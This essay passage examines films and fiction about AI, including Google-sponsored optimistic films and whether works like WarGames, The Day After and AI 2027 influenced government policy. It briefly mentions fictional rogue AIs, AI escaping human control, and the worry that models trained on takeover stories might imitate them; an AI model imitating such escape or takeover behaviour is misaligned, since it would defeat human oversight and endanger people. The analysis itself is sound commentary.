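Google, by contrast, has funded films because it believes too many stories about technology are bleak. In 2025 it started AI on Screen with Range Media Partners, a talent and production company, to commission short films over 18 months. Google's *A short film program to explore AI on screen* describes the aim as exploring "the ways we want to coexist with this technology", including emotional and ethical dilemmas. Film Stories' *Google launches 'AI on screen' initiative* quotes Mira Lane, a Google vice president, complaining that films about technology are "overwhelmingly characterized by a dystopian perspective".

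In the first film, *Sweetwater*, the son of a dead celebrity returns to his childhood home and meets a holographic AI version of his mother. Michael Keaton directed and stars in the film, which his son Sean Douglas wrote. Google held the premiere at a New York cinema, followed by a discussion of grief and "generative ghosts", the term Google's *AI on Screen premiere* uses for digital versions of dead people. The second, *Lucid*, by Sammi Cohen, follows a couple who risk everything on a device that lets them share dreams.

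Neither plot sounds like an advertisement, and an encounter with a dead mother's hologram could be disturbing. According to a Los Angeles Times report reproduced by Slashdot, the films last 15 to 20 minutes and Google doesn't promote its products in them. They differ from *The Terminator* mainly in their subject, which is how a family or a couple might live with a new technology rather than who controls a superintelligence, or whether anyone can. A viewer might learn something true about grief and AI from *Sweetwater*, but the film doesn't support or rebut the argument about misalignment.

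Google has also backed a much larger project, the $3.5 million Future Vision XPRIZE. It invited filmmakers to submit three-minute trailers or short films showing "positive visions of the future", as Fortune (2026) reported. Five finalists were to receive $100,000 each, and the winner another $2.5 million to make a full-length film. Google announced in September that *The Gifted* had won, in *Watch the winning trailer from the Future Vision XPRIZE, The Gifted* (2026). Such a film could help with the imagination gap, people's difficulty in describing a good future in any detail. It would help more if it also showed how people had avoided bad futures.

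Google's announcements about *Sweetwater* cover a premiere and festival plans but give no viewing figures or evidence of what audiences thought. Neither side knows whether its films improve anyone's understanding.

### Who pays, and for what

Google has an interest in reassuring people about AI. The report that Slashdot reproduced says the company has much riding on persuading consumers that AI can be "a force for good, or at least not evil". Darren Aronofsky's studio is using Google's AI tools to produce three short films in a separate project. The Los Angeles Times article *Hollywood isn't ready for AI. These people are diving in anyway* (2025) says people online tend to treat such news as a declaration of loyalty to Skynet. Google also sells AI tools to filmmakers, and its *Building a community-led future for AI in film with Sundance Institute* lists AI on Screen alongside Flow, its AI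 filmmaking tool.

In June 2026, Google invested about $75 million in A24, which released *Ex Machina* in American cinemas, as part of a research partnership on AI filmmaking (Constantin, 2026, *Google invests $75 million in A24*). In October, *Google ingresa en Hollywood con una misión* (Infobae, 2026) described a film and television company that Google had formed with a talent agency. According to the headline, the company's mission was to banish the fear of AI.

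The organisations that issue warnings have interests too. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI and needs public support for them. 80,000 Hours wants some viewers to change careers, and most of Rational Animations' known funding came from donors concerned about AI risk. None of them makes money by selling an AI product, so their financial interest is smaller than Google's, but a campaigner can also be reluctant to fund a film that weakens the campaign. The invitations to filmmakers show how much of the message each sponsor decided in advance:

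| Programme | Sponsor or backer | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Imagined | Future of Life Institute | Work explaining superintelligence and how it might threaten humanity |
| Keep the Future Human | Future of Life Institute | Work exploring or illustrating an essay's key messages |
| AI on Screen | Google | Stories about the emotional and ethical dilemmas of living with AI |
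| Future Vision XPRIZE | Google and others | Positive visions of the future |

The wording of AI on Screen gave filmmakers the most freedom, but Google and its partner still choose which proposals to fund, and the finished films don't show which ones they rejected. Keep The Future Human, the contest that produced the browser game *The Choice Before Us*, gave entrants less freedom because every entry had to present the essay's messages in some way. In its earlier contest, the institute gave entrants a reading list that included arguments against the risk, but suggested using them to answer a sceptical audience.

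A sponsor's interest doesn't make a film wrong, and the viewer-minute formula can't show which side is right, because its alignment weight depends on the donor's values. A film that scores 1 for the Future of Life Institute might score −1 for someone who wants faster AI development. Viewers would learn more from knowing who paid for a film and what was in the invitation than from its score.

### Would a realistic disaster film help?

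People worried about AI have also debated online whether someone should make a realistic film or novel about an AI catastrophe. Supporters think the subject suits popular drama because it involves overconfident scientists and quarrels between cautious and aggressive leaders. A story with a plot like *Jurassic Park*'s could reach people who would never read an essay about misalignment. One supporter advised writers to get to know publishers and directors, because any single story will probably fail and success depends largely on luck.

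Sceptics questioned every later step, arguing that a film could find an audience without making people take AI risk seriously, and that people could take it seriously without doing anything to reduce it. One sceptic thought fiction was too abstract to persuade many people and suggested making a documentary series about real accidents, or waiting for the news to report them. Engagious' focus groups offer some support for this view in their reactions to the Hugging Face break-in, but participants also compared the incident with films, so fiction and news may work better together.

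A frightening film could also have the wrong effect. Shepherd now thinks that AI stories, including her own, are often gloomy enough to discourage people. But hopeful visions of the future barely move her, so she wants her next project to make preventing a disaster look exciting. That seems promising, because it would give viewers something to want other than utopia. Another risk is that a government that takes a disaster film seriously will try to build superintelligence before its rivals do.

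Another objection is that realistic stories about dangerous AI might increase the danger, because developers train AI systems on text that includes fiction. A model might learn from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave, and imitate it. One participant cited Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* as an example. Even if this is a serious problem, one more film would add little to a century of stories about rebellious machines, and developers can decide what to include in the training data.

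The supporters' best precedent was *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, because Ronald Reagan watched it and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". The viewer-minute formula can account for such a case by weighting the audience, and Abramovitch suggested that an audience of only the American president might deserve a weight of a billion.

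## When fiction reaches governments

A president who is worried by a film can ask his generals about it within days, and they have to answer. This makes stories about films that changed policy popular, but few of them come with good evidence. Good evidence that a work influenced a government would show when an official saw or read it, what the official then asked for, and what decision resulted. It would also give reason to think that without the work, the decision would have come later, been different or not been made at all. The evidence for *WarGames* meets this standard better than the evidence for any work about superintelligence.

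### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

*WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, opened on June 3, 1983. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) uses interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what followed. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David the next night. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks with his security advisers and 16 members of Congress, he recounted the plot. Some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". On September 17, 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security.

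Vessey could answer so quickly because some officials had known about the problem for years. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into computers on a shared network. Vessey passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and former National Security Agency (NSA) analyst. Latham was a friend of Ware's and knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems. Ware's warning had failed to reach the president through the bureaucracy, but it reached him through the film because Ware had also advised the screenwriters. He had told them that some officers left open a way into the military's computer so that they could work from home.

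*WarGames* also reached Reagan through luck. In MEL Magazine's oral history *How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, screenwriter Lawrence Lasker recalls that the Reagans used to come to his parents' dinner parties. Shortly before the film opened, he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade, signalled that he would call her, and arranged the screening.

Government papers support Kaplan's account in part. An early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA cover note dated September 7, 1983. According to the note, a small group was rewriting a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and adding computers was a significant change. The group first met on August 29, about twelve weeks after Reagan saw the film. Both the timing and the change are what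 one would expect if Reagan's question had started the work. But the NSA, which wrote the first draft, had its own reason to include computers, because the directive would give it authority over them.

Neither the note nor the signed directive mentions the film. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) treats foreign spying as the main danger, and terrorists and criminals as further threats. An undated White House draft has a clause on foreigners buying or leasing property that could threaten American communications, a concern carried over from the 1977 directive. Congress was pushing in the same direction, and its audit office, GAO, cites a House subcommittee's April 1984 report on computer security.

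The film therefore probably led to the directive sooner and may have widened it to cover computers, but the argument for it didn't come from the film. Officials would very likely have revised the 1977 policy anyway, though perhaps later and without a president's attention.

The policy soon met resistance. Kaplan writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing every computer network in the country, including private ones, and that Congress passed a law overriding it. Under the directive, however, the government was only to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" the owners of private systems. MEL Magazine understates the directive's effect by stating that the committee it called for never came into being. The Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) belongs to a numbered series of policies issued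 under the directive, so the directive's organization did operate for a while.

*WarGames* also affected legislation. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees considering the first federal anti-hacking bills watched clips from the film and that people described it as a realistic picture of the threat. The clips were unusually relevant because they showed someone doing what the bills would forbid. The bills led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, still the main federal law on hacking.

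The film's other warning is closer to AI risk. The teenager starts the crisis, but it becomes dangerous because the military has let a computer control its missiles, and the computer can't distinguish a game from a war. Lasker recalls that the general in charge of the real command centre welcomed this part of the story, because the Pentagon kept pressing him to take humans out of the loop to save time. The published text of the directive doesn't address who, or what, may decide to launch a missile. Officials acted only on the break-in, for which they already had experts and a policy to revise.

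### *The Day After*

*The Day After* reached far more people than a cinema film could but had less visible effect on policy. The television network ABC broadcast it on November 20, 1983. It shows a nuclear attack on the United States and its effects on ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, the largest ever for a television film.

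Activists who wanted a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties for *The Day After*, while supporters of Reagan's policy feared mass panic. Both expected the film to change minds. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) tested this with random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. Views on weapons and nuclear war shifted little. The one surprise was a rise in support for Reagan.

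Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects because they asked different questions. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and had less desire to survive one. They also felt less able to help prevent a war, yet more of them intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the publicity surrounding the film, though other news from those tense weeks may have contributed.

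Viewers also interpreted the film through the opinions they already held. Overpeck describes two politically active families on a television news programme. They agreed that the film opposed nuclear deterrence, but one called it propaganda and the other a slap in the face to people who had been complacent.

Even a large shift among viewers might not have changed government policy. By 1982, according to Overpeck, polls showed as many as eight in ten Americans in favour of a freeze, and Reagan still opposed it. If the film had converted another million adults, support would have risen by less than one percentage point. A president can order a study or propose a treaty without majority support, so changing a president's mind can have a greater effect than persuading millions of viewers.

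Nobody can predict what one viewer will conclude from a film. Reagan watched a tape almost six weeks before the broadcast and wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for October 10 that it left him "greatly depressed." People who quote those words often leave out his conclusion that America had to "do all we can to have a deterrent" and see that there was never a nuclear war. The activists wanted the film to turn viewers against deterrence, but Reagan took it as a reason to keep the deterrent. Marcus Abramovitch suggests that a president might count for a billion ordinary viewers, and that applies even when the president draws a conclusion the activists did not want.

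On November 18, Reagan described *The Day After* as "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that the administration would "take it over" by presenting it as support for existing policy. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the broadcast to make that case. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for the day of the broadcast mentions an Errol Flynn film he had watched that afternoon but not *The Day After*. He kept insisting that new American missiles go to Europe, and Overpeck finds that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy.

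Some people think the film mattered more in the long run. GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) discusses a book by the television producer David Craig, subtitled *How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War*. Reagan did later pursue disarmament, and in 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. But the film had been broadcast four years earlier, before Gorbachev came to power.

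Reagan also had better reasons than the film to fear nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes a 1982 briefing on the war plans, which included an estimate that a Soviet attack could kill 80 million people. On November 18, 1983, the day he wrote about taking over the film, he attended another briefing on the plans and called it "a most sobering experience". According to the Heritage Foundation's review of *1983* and *The Brink*, he also learned that day that Soviet leaders thought America might soon attack first. Because these influences all pushed him the same way, a diary entry can't show how much the film added.

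Mark Weinberg, an aide who attended the Camp David screenings, told MEL Magazine that films did not influence Reagan's efforts to eliminate nuclear weapons, because Reagan had formed his views long before. Weinberg also said that *WarGames* "reinforced" the president's commitment. Both statements could be true, since a film can reinforce a belief it did not create, but a former aide also has a reason to play down Hollywood's influence on the president.

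### A president watches *Mission: Impossible*

The best-known AI case is weaker. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden was about to sign an executive order requiring leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023), he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. In the film's opening minutes, a rogue AI called the Entity, the villain, sinks a submarine and kills the crew. Deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, who watched with Biden, said that if the president hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

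Reed worded his remark as a conditional. He was joking about a president who was already concerned, and did not say that the film had led to the order. The report does not date the screening or mention any questions Biden asked afterwards, but it describes months of meetings with scientists, executives and civil society groups, including one in June, before the film reached cinemas. Biden had seen fake images of himself and learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. According to the report, such fakes led him to give priority to labelling AI-generated material, so that part of the order can be traced to a cause other than the film.

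Opponents still used the anecdote. The American Family Association's *Biden's AI policy is based on a movie* (2023) treats a film watched one evening as the basis of a policy. It quotes a critic, identified as Denton, who complained that leaders rely on a "sci-fi depiction" of AI and chase the "shiny object" they see in a film. He accepted that killer robots might become real but thought other dangers were more important. His argument about priorities is fair, but it doesn't apply to rules on test results and fake images, which addressed products that already existed.

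The lawmakers who smiled at Reagan's account of *WarGames* made a similar mistake. They judged the danger by where he had heard of it, while Vessey checked whether it was real. The film scholar David Kirby told MEL Magazine that scientists sometimes advise filmmakers so that people will find a danger harder to laugh off. Advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, for example, hoped to reduce the "giggle factor" around asteroids.

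### *AI 2027* and *The Matrix* in Washington

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Six days later, on May 21, 2025, Douthat released an interview with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Vance did not dismiss a pause if AI began to escape human control, but he worried that China would carry on.

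This is an achievement for a self-published forecast, since the vice president was discussing a possibility that many politicians would have treated as absurd. But Vance's worry about China is also what leads the characters in *AI 2027* to disaster. He may have taken the scenario as a reason to move fast, or he may have held that view before he read it. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* points out that Douthat set existential risk aside when he asked Vance about AI's downsides, so Vance's answer can't show whether he had understood the argument about misalignment.

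A request like Reagan's would be stronger evidence. Vance could, for instance, have asked officials whether inspectors could tell if China was obeying a pause, but no such request is publicly known. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (September 2026) contrasted his unease with the administration's support for deregulation. His remarks were about the personification of AI and some uses of the technology, which have little to do with the plot of *AI 2027*.

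Legislators also use fiction to illustrate positions they already hold. At a House hearing on June 25, 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*. He told his colleagues that the film's "rogue AI army" was a form of artificial general intelligence, then warned that China was making "an all-out push" to dominate that technology (U.S. Congress, 2025). The clip illustrates a different danger from the one in his speech, because machines that nobody can control would be no safer if America built them first.

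No hearing or speech in 2026 appears to have used a film, novel or game so prominently. Real events have given legislators more direct reasons to worry. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) attributes growing concern about loss of control to recent cyber incidents. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (The Next Web, 2026) announced a September 16 meeting with the researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, describes an earlier House discussion in which members raised AI's energy demand and its use in the war with Iran.

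### How the cases compare

| Work and official | Exposure | Request that followed | Decision | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames*, Reagan | June 4, 1983 | Asked whether a break-in could happen | Computer security directive, 1984 | Good for the timing, weaker for the content |
| *WarGames*, Congress | Clips at hearings | None known | Anti-hacking laws | Moderate |
| *The Day After*, Reagan | October 10, 1983 | None known | None soon afterwards | Weak |
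| *Mission: Impossible*, Biden | 2023, exact date unknown | None known | Executive order already in preparation or driven by other concerns | Weak |
| *AI 2027*, Vance | By May 2025 | None known | None known | Shows exposure only |
| *The Matrix*, Krishnamoorthi | Clip shown June 25, 2025 | None known | None known | Shows use as an illustration only |

The lack of a request doesn't prove that a work had no influence. Officials may change their minds without telling anyone, or without knowing why. Few respondents in the "killer robots" survey named science fiction as a source of their fears, and they too may not have known what influenced them. But the same uncertainty applies to every briefing and news report an official sees, so it is no reason to credit the film.

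People retell the *WarGames* story because the film influenced policy, so even this case can't show how often fiction does. ABC News repeated the story in July 2026, moving straight from Reagan's question to new security rules without mentioning Ware or the 1977 directive. In his book *Dark Territory*, excerpted by Barnes & Noble, Kaplan remarks that Vessey had "grown accustomed to such queries". Reagan had evidently asked other questions of this kind, but hardly anyone writes about the ones that led nowhere.

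The Reagans watched films at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights. If they saw 300 in eight years and one led to a directive, the success rate would be one in 300, even though Reagan loved films and could give orders to the Pentagon. A filmmaker who had heard only about *WarGames* might guess one in three. Historians could get a better estimate by listing every film Reagan watched there and searching his papers for any question or order that followed.
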